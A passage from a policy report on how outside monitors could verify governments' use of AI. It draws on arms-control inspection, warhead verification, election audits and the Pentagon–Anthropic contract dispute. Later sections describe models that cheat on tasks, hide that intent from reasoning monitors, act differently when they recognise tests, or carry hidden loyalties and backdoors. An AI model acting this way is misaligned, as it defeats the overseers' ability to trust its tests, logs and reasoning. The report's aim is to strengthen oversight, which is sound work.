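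Publication is also a matter of degree. The CTIVD told the Dutch public which rules the services had broken, without naming a target or revealing a method. Secrecy limits cleared monitors' freedom to reach a public verdict less than it limits others' ability to check that verdict. Nobody outside the services can repeat the CTIVD's search, whereas anyone can add up Hungary's polling station results. Dutch citizens may be willing to trust a committee that their parliament helped to choose, but a foreign government would have less reason to. Arms control has had to deal with inspectors from rival states for decades.

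### How chemical weapons inspectors work around secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and gives inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague the right to look for them. Under Article IX, any member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere on that state's territory, including at a military base. The accused state cannot refuse. The organisation's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

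The host can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons through managed access. This means that it may hide unrelated secrets but must still show what is needed to settle the question asked. The convention's verification annex lists permitted measures:

- Staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers.
- The host may limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present.
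- Inspectors may have to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.
- In exceptional cases, only one inspector may enter a particular area.

The host must then make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered is not connected with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a sheet or let an inspector look into a room from the door. The host therefore cannot end the inspection by citing secrecy and must answer the question another way.

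The restriction on samples is especially useful because a full chemical analysis might reveal the composition of a secret rocket fuel. Inspectors can instead use an instrument set to report only listed chemicals, which shows whether any are present without describing the fuel.

No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. Inspectors have used managed access in routine visits and exercises, but never in a challenge inspection, which would be its hardest test. A request amounts to an accusation, may expose the intelligence behind it, and will embarrass the accuser if inspectors find nothing. The organisation cannot start a challenge inspection itself, so a government must be willing to accept these risks. A treaty on state AI could avoid this problem by letting the monitor choose some sites or by drawing them at random.

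Some of the measures would transfer directly to AI monitoring. A monitor checking whether an agency spies on domestic opponents could read its search records with the names of foreign targets covered. But the host can keep chemical weapons inspectors out of a site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Traces of a nerve agent may survive four and a half days of cleaning, whereas an operator could delete a banned AI model in minutes. Inspectors also watch the vehicles that leave a chemical site, which would not stop an operator from sending a model out through a cable.

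AI also makes it harder to protect secrets while giving inspectors the evidence they need. Weapons inspectors can test a tank while a sheet hides the missile beside it. But a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) contain both its military abilities and any disposition to obey unlawful orders, and nobody knows how to let inspectors examine that disposition while keeping the abilities secret.

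### Comparing warheads without revealing the design

Nuclear disarmament poses a similar problem. If a state promises to dismantle 100 warheads, inspectors need to know that the objects being dismantled are real warheads, but the state must not reveal their design. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, proposed a solution based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

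One method of verifying nuclear warheads compares an object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It sends neutrons through each and counts those that reach an array of detectors behind it. The counts would normally form a picture of the inside, so the host hides the picture in advance.

1. Both sides agree on a total that every detector should show at the end, for example 1,000.
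2. The host, which knows the design, secretly works out how many neutrons will pass through the reference warhead to each detector. If it expects 300 at one position, it preloads that detector with 700 counts. If it expects 600 at another, it preloads 400.
3. The host prepares two sets of detectors in this way and claims that they are equivalent.
4. The inspector chooses at random which set to place behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test.
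5. They expose both objects to the same neutrons, and the inspector reads the totals.

If the objects match, every detector shows about 1,000. The reading is never exact, because neutrons arrive at random, but the random variation reveals nothing either. If the preload and the neutron count both follow a Poisson distribution, so does their sum:

Poisson(1,000 − T) + Poisson(T) = Poisson(1,000)

Here T is the secret number of neutrons expected at that position, and it cancels out of the result. The variation is about √1,000, or 32 counts, at every detector.

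If the host submits a fake that lets through 450 neutrons where the real warhead lets through 300, the detector behind it shows about 1,150, which exceeds the expected 1,000 by nearly five times the normal variation. The host could hide this by preloading one set with 550 instead of 700. But if the inspector puts that set behind the genuine warhead, the detector shows only 850. The host has an even chance of guessing correctly each time, so its chance of getting through five rounds is 1 in 32.

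The proposed detectors record neutrons as visible bubbles in a gel, so that neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The method was tested in computer simulations. In 2016, a later team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated it physically, using arrangements of metal cubes, not warheads.

The method shows only that two objects are the same, so if the reference is a fake, a copy of it will pass. Inspectors would want to take the reference from somewhere a state is unlikely to keep a fake, such as a randomly chosen missile on active duty.

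### Confidential checks on AI computing

The nearest AI equivalent is checking whether a model has changed since inspectors tested it. A computer can turn a model's weights into a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single weight but does not reveal the weights. Inspectors could record the hash during testing and compare it with the hash of the model in use a month later. This would catch an engineer who replaced the approved model after the inspection.

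But a model is easier to copy than a warhead, so a matching fingerprint on one machine doesn't show which model is on another. Inspectors would also need to know that the machine had calculated the fingerprint from the model that soldiers use, much as warhead inspectors need to find a genuine warhead to compare others against.

Cryptographers can also link a particular answer to a particular model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang used a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the weights, that a language model with 13 billion parameters had computed its output correctly. Each proof took up to 15 minutes, which is too long to prove every answer from a system that handles thousands of requests an hour, but a monitor could ask for proofs of a few answers chosen at random.

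A faster approach uses secure hardware. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed running both the model and the monitor's tests in a sealed part of a computer. This hides the test questions from the model's owner and the weights from the monitor. The hardware then signs a statement of which model took which test and how it scored. They built a prototype with Meta's Llama 3.1.

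The weakness is that whoever possesses the machine can attack its hardware directly. In October 2025 researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine's memory, which is difficult for an ordinary hacker to get but easy for an army that owns the machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, proposes putting AI chips in tamper-resistant enclosures with a separate processor to enforce agreed rules.

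In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification for large-scale AI: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They argue against relying on any single device, because if one layer fails, another may still expose the violation. They acknowledge that many of the technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

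These proposals mainly concern agreements about large data centres. For governments' own use of AI, Forethought suggests comprehensive logs and software that automatically reports suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, ideally a congressional committee or something like the secret court that authorises intelligence surveillance. Only people with clearances would see the details, so the public would have to take the overseers' word, as in the Netherlands. Forethought also proposes letting national security whistleblowers speak to Congress, which would partly address this because an employee could report a system that produced no logs.

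### Which questions could have a yes-or-no answer

Confidential methods work best on precise questions about things that both sides can identify.

| Question | Possible method | What a satisfactory answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the model that evaluators tested? | Compare fingerprints | Whether other machines run a different model |
| Did a training run stay below an agreed amount of computing? | Check records from the chips | Whether there are unlisted chips |
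| Does the model refuse a set of unlawful orders? | Run hidden tests on secure hardware | How it responds to orders not in the test |
| Did an authorised officer sign off on every target? | Prove that each log entry has a valid signature | Whether the officer examined the target, and whether the log is complete |
| Are any members of parliament on a watch list? | Compare two encrypted lists | Whether the agency supplied the real list |

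Governments would also limit how many yes-or-no questions a monitor could ask, because answers that reveal little individually can reveal much more together. For example, a monitor could ask whether a system can find more than 500 targets an hour, then more than 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten such questions would be enough to determine any whole number from 1 to 1,000. The two sides would have to agree on the questions in advance, just as chemical weapons inspectors work from an agreed list of chemicals.

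Finding out whose orders a system obeys is much harder. A test can show whether a model refuses certain orders, and a log can show which accounts gave it instructions. But the answer also depends on who controls those accounts, who can change the model's instructions, and who can dismiss the officer with the password. If two armies ran the same model, comparing the two copies or their fingerprints would not reveal that one army's commander answered to parliament and the other's was the president's brother.

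Checking whom a government uses a system against raises another problem. The encrypted comparison of lists could reveal that an agency is watching a member of parliament, but not whether it has a good reason, such as evidence that the member is spying for a foreign power. A list with no politicians on it might still be full of their assistants, donors and relatives. Lawful surveillance has no reference case like the genuine warhead against which other warheads are compared. To judge whether an operation was lawful, someone has to read the file and weigh the evidence, as the TIB does for each request it reviews.

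## Inspecting voting machines and inspecting AI models

When a machine or a website records votes, election observers can see the voter and the screen but cannot tell whether the program stored the vote correctly. Election specialists have largely solved this problem for machines that work alongside paper ballots, without relying on reading the code. Their solution is worth studying for AI models because even the engineers who build a model cannot fully explain its behaviour from its weights.

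### Why observers do not certify machines

The Declaration of Principles gives observers access to voting technology, but the same paragraph requires the host to accept that missions "may not certify technologies as acceptable". The ACE Project's text gives no reason for this, but the rest of the Declaration suggests one. Observers do not run elections, and approving a machine is part of running one. Officials could also blame observers who had certified a machine if it later failed. And a mission that stays for a few weeks can hardly vouch for a large program, or for every machine that runs it on election day.

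Observers can instead find out whether others can check the machines. Under paragraphs 14 and 16, hosts should let parties and citizen groups monitor electronic technology in polling stations and counting centres. Under paragraph 15, missions should assess whether the parties can verify every stage. A mission can therefore report that nobody outside the election office could check the count, without claiming to know whether the count was right.

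ODIHR kept to this role in Estonia, where people can vote over the internet. In September 2024 a deputy speaker of the Estonian parliament asked ODIHR to review the law on internet voting and to say whether it was "justified and safe" to keep using the system. ODIHR's *Opinion on the Regulation of Internet Voting* (2025) reviewed the safeguards but left that question to the Estonian state. If a defence ministry asked a monitor to declare a targeting system safe, the monitor would have good reason to reply in the same way.

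### What Germany's Constitutional Court required

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, some constituencies used voting machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only electronically and reported totals at the end of the day. The national measurement institute had tested sample machines, but the public could not read its reports or the source code. Two citizens complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the judges that someone with brief training could replace a machine's storage chip in less than five minutes. It also said an altered machine could be set to produce a chosen result and still pass a test election.

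In March 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) held that every citizen must be able to check the central steps of an election "reliably and without any special prior technical knowledge". The machines did not allow this, so their use was unconstitutional whether or not anyone had tampered with them. The judges left open whether the machines met the technical rules, and they did not annul the election.

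The government had pointed to official testing, guarded storage, comparison with an approved sample and criminal penalties for fraud. Officials defending a secret AI system would probably offer a similar list. The court ruled that no combination of such measures could make up for the citizen's inability to check. Even publishing the source code would help little, because only specialists could evaluate it. The judges also worried about scale, because one altered program can change the votes on every machine that runs it, while falsifying paper ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery. An AI model that thousands of officials use has the same weakness.

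The interior ministry objected that letting anyone verify an election down to the last technical detail would be excessive. But the court did not require citizens to understand the machines. It allowed electronic counting as long as voters also leave a record that people can read, such as a printed slip or a scanned paper ballot.

The judges also rejected the argument that the secret ballot justified less public control. An election keeps each person's vote secret but makes almost everything else public, so people can check the total without learning how anyone voted. An intelligence agency wants to keep much more secret, including aggregate figures.

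### Software independence and the paper ballot

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, named the property that the German judges would later ask for in legal terms. A voting system has software independence if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. Any software failure that changes the result must therefore leave evidence that people can find without examining the software. A touchscreen machine that keeps only an electronic total fails this test because there is nothing to compare the total with. A scanner that reads paper ballots meets it, provided officials keep the ballots safe and someone checks them against the total.

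Looking at all of them would mean counting the whole election again by hand. A risk-limiting audit usually gives strong evidence with far less work. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe a version that compares individual ballots with their electronic records:

1. Officials list where every paper ballot is stored. This list is the sampling frame.
2. Auditors check that the machine's records of individual ballots add up to the announced result.
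3. They draw ballots at random, read each one themselves, and compare it with the machine's record of the same ballot.
4. They stop once the evidence is strong enough. Otherwise they continue, if necessary until they have counted every ballot by hand.

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop early if the announced winner actually lost. With a risk limit of 10 per cent, an audit has at least a 90 per cent chance of correcting a wrong result, whether the cause was a bug, a broken scanner or fraud.

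If the auditors find no discrepancies, they can stop at a 10 per cent risk limit after checking

n ≥ 4.8 / m

ballots, where *m* is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. Suppose 10,000 people vote, and the machine reports 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. The lead is 500 votes, so *m* is 0.05 and the auditors need 96 ballots.

The constant is based on how many ballots must be wrong if the result is wrong. Recording a vote for the loser as one for the winner changes the lead by two votes, so a false lead of 5 per cent requires errors on at least 2.5 per cent of ballots. The chance that 96 random draws miss all of them is 0.975^96, or about 8.8 per cent. By this simple calculation 91 ballots would be enough, but Lindeman and Stark use a slightly more cautious rule that also allows for a few errors. Their constant is 2 × 1.03905 × ln(10), or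 about 4.79.

| Winner's lead | Ballots to check if no errors appear | If one ballot shows a loser's vote recorded for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 118 |
| 5% | 96 | 236 |
| 2% | 240 | 590 |
| 1% | 480 | 1,180 |

Where a machine cannot report how it read each ballot, auditors can sample the paper ballots to check whether the reported winner is ahead. As with a parallel vote tabulation, the number they need hardly depends on the size of the electorate. In California, where 13.7 million people voted in the presidential election of 2008, auditors could have confirmed Barack Obama's victory at the same risk limit with about 97 ballots. Confirming a win with 52 per cent of the vote would have taken about 3,860. Observers can check the arithmetic by hand.

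Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit of paper ballots "might be mere theater" unless officials can show that nobody has altered, added or removed any. The audit thus replaces trust in software with trust in ballot boxes, seals and the people who guard them, but ordinary observers can watch the boxes.

### Internet voting in Estonia

Estonia's internet voters leave no paper ballot. In the parliamentary election of March 2023 they cast 51 per cent of all votes, outnumbering paper voters for the first time. After most polling stations had reported, but before officials added the internet votes, the right-wing party EKRE led the Reform Party by 24.9 per cent to 20.3. In the final result Reform had 31.2 per cent and EKRE 16.1. Leading EKRE politicians said the election had been stolen.

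ODIHR (2023) called these claims unsubstantiated and noted that online voters preferred different parties from people who voted at polling stations. That difference is enough to explain the change. But the election office could not settle the argument by opening a ballot box and counting the internet votes in front of EKRE.

Estonia's online voting system has two checks in place of a physical ballot box. For 30 minutes after voting, a voter can use a phone to check that the system recorded the right choice, and an independent auditor later recalculates parts of the count. ODIHR's experts found weaknesses in both. An altered voting program could deceive a voter who used the phone check, though doing this on a large scale unnoticed would be difficult. The auditor did not check the step that removes votes when people vote again, so an insider might have been able to influence which votes were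 deleted. The source code was public, but without enough instructions for anyone to confirm that it matched the program voters were using.

ODIHR recommended "end-to-end verifiability", which uses cryptography to let people check that the system recorded votes as voters intended and counted all the recorded votes. Willemson (2025), in *Recommendations to OSCE/ODIHR (on how to give better recommendations for Internet voting)*, complained that ODIHR should define the term exactly. He also argued that Estonia could not carry out some of ODIHR's recommendations and that others would weaken the system in other ways. Willemson works for Cybernetica, the company that built the voting software, so he had an interest in the dispute. But his request for a definition was reasonable, and ODIHR supplied one in its opinion of June 2025. The definition excludes any check that would let voters prove how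 the system counted their own vote, because they could then prove to others how they had voted.

According to the same opinion, observers in Estonia have a right only to "visual observation", which ODIHR considers insufficient to establish that internet voting was accurate. Estonia's Supreme Court has ruled that the right to observe does not include a right to run checks on the system. A committee of the Estonian Academy of Sciences suggested that nobody can audit certain technical stages, partly because those stages depend on other companies.

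In late November 2026 Estonia's Supreme Court blocked a plan to let people vote by phone in the 2027 parliamentary election. According to ERR News' *Estonia's top court overturns decision to allow mobile device voting in 2027 election*, the judges objected that voters would have to get the program from Apple's and Google's app stores, which may modify it and which Estonia could not realistically supervise. They held that this could damage confidence in the election even without tampering. Voting by computer continues, but Märt Põder, a critic, says in ERR News' *Observers say e-voting organization could be improved* that the auditor never confirmed that the election computers were running the published code.

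Better cryptography might one day give internet voting software independence. But most voters could not check a mathematical proof that satisfies engineers, so internet voting might still fall short of the German standard. Estonia publishes its voting code, invites ODIHR and lets any citizen attend the count, yet its observers still cannot confirm the result for themselves. Observers of secret AI systems would have less access than this, so they would probably find it even harder to verify what those systems do.

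### What an AI system leaves behind

Auditors can check an election result without trusting the voting machine's code because voters leave a separate record of their votes. Everyone agrees that the machine should report the number of marks beside each name. Lindeman and Stark's method assumes that every ballot has a correct reading under rules fixed before the audit starts. Voters also want the record to be right, and can look at it before putting it in the ballot box.

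Government AI systems differ in how much they leave behind outside their own software.

| System | Outside record | What an auditor could count | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that proposes targets | Weapons used, footage, evidence from the place struck | Strikes without a matching approval | Whether the target was lawful |
| One that searches private data | Warrants, phone companies' records of requests | Searches without a matching warrant | Whether the reasons for the search were good |
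| One that advises a head of government | Minutes and decisions | How often independent experts disagree with the advice | Whether the advice was slanted |

Targeting is the closest to voting because a strike has physical effects. If a targeting system's log shows 400 missiles fired but 430 are missing from the army's stores, somebody has to explain the other 30. Surveillance leaves less evidence. In the Netherlands, the TIB, which decides whether intrusive operations may begin, has its own file of every request it approved. An auditor could compare that file with what the intelligence services' systems did. But an agency that searches data it already holds may leave no trace outside its own computers.

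Advice is the hardest thing to audit. Suppose a model tells a president that an order is lawful. An auditor could send a sample of such questions to independent lawyers and record how often they disagree with the model. But lawyers also disagree with one another, so the auditor could calculate the model's error rate only if everyone had first accepted some panel's answers as correct.

Even with a perfect outside record, AI auditors could not rely on a small sample as election auditors do. Checking 96 ballots is enough in the example because a few wrong ballots cannot change the winner. But a single unlawful order may matter, and random sampling is as bad at finding one order among a million requests as at finding one dangerous system among hundreds. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding that order, auditors would have to read 900,000 requests. Sampling can still estimate how often a system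 makes routine mistakes, but to catch rare abuse, people or software would have to read every request.

The voter's role also has no obvious replacement. An officer who misuses a surveillance system has good reason to want a false record, and the person under surveillance, who would want an accurate one, usually doesn't know there is a record.

### Logs as an audit trail

The best candidate for a replacement is a complete log of what a system was asked and what it did. Forethought proposes logs that would be federal records, which officials must preserve by law. It also suggests automated flagging, which would deal with the volume of logs.

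Engineers can make a log tamper-evident with a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that could identify a model's weights. The system calculates each new entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes an entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An overseer who receives the latest hash at the end of each day can later recalculate the chain from the log and check that the hashes match. The hash doesn't reveal what the log contains, so even a foreign or uncleared body could hold it.

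This proves only that a log has not changed since the overseer received the hash, not that the entries were true or that none were missing. If the AI system writes its own log, a hidden fault could falsify the log as easily as any other output. The German judges rejected a similar arrangement when they ruled that a voting machine's printed summary was not enough, because it only repeated the machine's own calculation.

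The recorder therefore has to be separate from the system it records. A device between the users and the model could copy every request and answer before either side could change them, and overseers could hold the keys to it. Weapons could also record the commands they receive, so that auditors could compare those records with the device's. A hidden change in the model could not then alter the evidence of what the model did. This would be close to software independence, but only for checking what the system did, not how good its decisions were.

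Several things could defeat this scheme in practice. An agency could run an unlogged copy of the model on other computers, and the log would miss that use just as a count misses ballots that never reach the box. Suppliers could keep a second record only if governments dropped the contract terms that forbid them to retain data. Ordinary record-keeping is also not as good as the scheme requires, as the CTIVD's findings on the Dutch services' access logs show.

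A complete log would also create risks. Foreign spies could use it to learn what an army was planning, and an ambitious leader could use it to find out which officers had asked the system whether an order was legal. A government could reduce these risks by encrypting the log so that two institutions, such as a court and a parliamentary committee, had to act together to open it. But software cannot flag entries it cannot read, so some program would still need access to the whole log.

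### Whether AI is easier to audit than an official

Forethought's claim that AI systems are easier to audit than officials relies on the systems' tendency to "think out loud". Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A human official who refuses a permit out of loyalty to the governing party may never reveal the real reason. A model with the same bias might write it down, and another model could search a million such texts overnight.

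Auditors can also ask a model the same question again with one fact changed. They can't do this with an official, who would remember the first answer, but a model has no memory of it unless someone gives it one. Suppose a police system rates how dangerous a demonstration is likely to be. An auditor could take 1,000 past requests, replace the name of the opposition party with that of the governing party, and see whether the ratings fall. The auditor would need the exact version of the model that produced the original ratings, and would have to run each request several times because a model's answers can vary at random.

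Inspectors can rely less on a model's written reasoning than on being able to repeat a question. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with hints about the answer, then examined cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument that left out what had changed the answer.

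Training can make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that software monitoring a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than software that monitored only its actions, which supports Forethought's claim. But when they penalised the model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A government agency could accidentally cause the same problem if it trained a model to keep embarrassing remarks out of the record.

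Another difficulty is that AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from users or deliberately doing badly in a test. In one of them, o3, covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that recognising a test made them less likely to act covertly. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

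The Chaos Computer Club described to the German judges a voting machine that behaves correctly in a test election but not in a real one. Election auditors avoid this problem by examining real ballots after a real vote. Auditors of AI could similarly give more weight to logs of real operations than to tests, because if a system behaves well only when examined, the logs will show the difference.

The researchers learned that the models recognised tests partly by reading the models' written reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. If that continues, auditors could lose their best evidence about whether a good test result is genuine, just as more depends on the tests.

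Human officials also behave better during inspections and give false reasons for what they do, so unreliable reasoning does not make AI harder to audit than people. Forethought's claim is strong for what a system did, provided that a separate device keeps the record, but the evidence so far is much weaker for why the system did it. A monitor should investigate any admission of bias in a system's written reasoning, but should not treat the lack of an admission as strong evidence that the system is unbiased.

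### Looking for secret loyalties

Secret loyalties are particularly hard to detect with either tests or logs. Someone stealing an election has to change votes in the election that auditors are about to examine. But a model secretly loyal to a general could follow every lawful order for years, leave no sign of that loyalty in its log, and then side with the general on the day of a coup. By the time the log showed anything, the people entitled to read it might no longer be in office.

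Testers could try to provoke the disloyal behaviour in advance, but they would have to guess what triggers it. If the trigger is a particular sequence of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^24 possible sequences, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 32 million years. A real trigger might be a broader situation that testers could more easily imagine, such as a constitutional crisis, but they would then have to simulate it convincingly enough that the model did not recognise it as a test.

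In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will reveal. The result is theoretical and doesn't show that anyone has hidden a political loyalty in a large language model this way, but it means that clean test results can never rule one out.

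Auditors do better when they can see more than the model's answers. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. They asked four teams who did not know the goal to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded by searching the data and using tools to interpret the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only question the model, failed.

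Three successes on one model are too few to establish a detection rate. The teams knew there was something to find, and nobody had designed the goal to stay hidden from experts. A monitor examining a military model would not know whether the model had a hidden loyalty, and an insider who planted one might also have removed the evidence from the training data. But the experiment does indicate that a monitor should ask to examine the model's weights and training data, since a right to question the finished model is much less useful. Governments that buy commercial models may not have either to share.

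Guarding the training process may be easier than searching the finished model for a hidden loyalty. Election officials protect paper ballots by recording who handled them from the polling station onwards. An AI company could keep a tamper-evident record of every change to a model's data, code and weights, and require two people from different teams to approve each change. Planting a loyalty would then require a conspiracy, at least while people rather than AI systems do the work. The record would have to begin early, because a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to a successor it helps to train.

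Governments could also arrange their systems so that one disloyal model cannot do much. Lindeman and Stark describe a way to audit a voting system that doesn't report how it read each ballot. Auditors scan the paper ballots again with a second, unofficial system, and count them all by hand if the two systems produce different winners. An army could similarly have models from two suppliers assess each proposed strike, and send every disagreement to a human officer. A model with a hidden loyalty could not then approve a strike alone. This protection depends on the two models being independent, which is hard to establish when companies train on much of the same data and sometimes on the output of one another's models. It also depends on the officer, who may be loyal to the same general as the disloyal model.

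## What a monitor would judge, to whom it would report, and what would follow

Suppose a monitor has read an army's logs and found that an AI system launched strikes without an officer's approval. The monitor now needs two things that election observers usually have: a rule that the army had already accepted, so that it can call this a violation, and someone to report to who can act on it.

### The rules behind an observer's verdict

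The broadest rule for elections is Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty with more than 170 parties. The article gives every citizen the right to vote and stand in "genuine periodic elections" with universal and equal suffrage and a secret ballot. The covenant has no exit clause, and when North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN committee that oversees the treaty concluded that no party could.

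The Copenhagen Document of 1990 is more detailed, although it is a political commitment and not a treaty. The states that adopted it, including Hungary, promised to count votes honestly, publish the results, and keep the state clearly separate from political parties. ODIHR applied the last of these promises in 2026 when it criticised Hungary's ruling party for blurring the line between party and state.

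Such rules let observers criticise a government that has broken none of its own laws. A parliament can draw constituency boundaries that favour the ruling party, and the officials who apply them act legally. ODIHR can still report that the boundaries violate equal suffrage.

Governments have also accepted some rules that apply to AI. Article 17 of the covenant forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, and the laws of war forbid attacks aimed at civilians, whatever software the attacker uses. But states have not agreed how often a targeting system may mistake a school for a barracks, or how many faces a police force may scan to find one suspect. Agreements specific to AI mostly exclude defence and national security. One exception is a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. Under it, armed forces should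 make their methods auditable, but only by their own defence personnel.

### The Pentagon's own rules

Without an international standard, a monitor could judge a government by that government's own rules. The Pentagon has two main sets of rules for AI, and neither would be easy for a monitor to use.

The first is the "Responsible AI" memo of May 2021, which lists six tenets. They cover governance, the trust of the people who use AI in combat, the life cycle of AI products, the requirements for new systems, cooperation with outside partners, and training. Most of them describe how the department should organise its work. The memo also reaffirms five ethical principles from 2020, which are easier to test. One calls for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and an inspector could ask for a demonstration. But the memo is not a formal instruction, and GAO found four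 projects out of ten whose requirements matched none of the principles. New leaders can also easily ignore a memo. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy that told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts.

The second is Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon revised in 2023. It covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

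A monitor could check whether the senior officials had signed. It would have difficulty judging what counts as "appropriate", which, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out, has no clear definition. The directive also does not cover software that only recommends targets to an officer, even if the officer accepts every recommendation within seconds. Nor would the directive do much about the danger in the coup scenarios. If a commander orders an autonomous weapon to fire on parliament, the commander breaks the law, but a weapon that obeys has still left the decision to a human, as the directive requires.

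| Rule | What it asks for | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 25 of the covenant | Genuine elections with equal suffrage | The parties to the treaty, by amendment |
| Copenhagen Document | Honest counts, published results, a state separate from parties | All the participating states together |
| Responsible AI memo | Sound governance, training and requirements | The Pentagon's leaders |
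| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgment over the use of force | The Pentagon's leaders, who must then tell Congress |
| A supplier's contract | Whatever the two sides agree | The Pentagon and the supplier |

### Anthropic's two exclusions

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over the last kind of rule in this table. *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives Anthropic's account of the negotiations. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, and in September it demanded access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up all but two of its restrictions.

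The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the company's reasons for those two. Anthropic did not believe that current frontier models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and it considered mass domestic surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights. The Pentagon answered that the law should govern how the armed forces use software. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, later celebrated a court victory by writing that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

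On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he would have the company designated a supply chain risk. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in department work.

Because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains how the wording of the statutes contributed. One statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under that statute, because a company that enforces its contract in good faith does not fit the description. She also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's First and Fifth Amendment rights.

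The other statute covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude, in the statute's sense, by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. He wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared a critical system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

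Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

The Pentagon had the better argument about who should make the rules. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can insist on two limits could insist on others, or drop these two when it needs the money. But "any lawful use" is a poor standard for a monitor. Agencies can lawfully buy a lot of personal data from brokers, so a monitor might have to pass a system that used such data to profile millions of people. The government's lawyers also interpret the law first, sometimes in secret. From 2006 a secret court repeatedly approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, so a monitor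 who asked in 2010 whether the programme was lawful would have heard that it was. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute the government relied on had never authorised it.

Anthropic's two exclusions would have given a monitor narrower questions, such as whether a weapon that used Claude could choose and attack a target with no person involved. But contracts too are flawed as public standards. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet the Pentagon kept OpenAI and excluded Anthropic. The contracts may differ in wording or in who decides whether a use is allowed, but outsiders cannot compare them without seeing the full texts.

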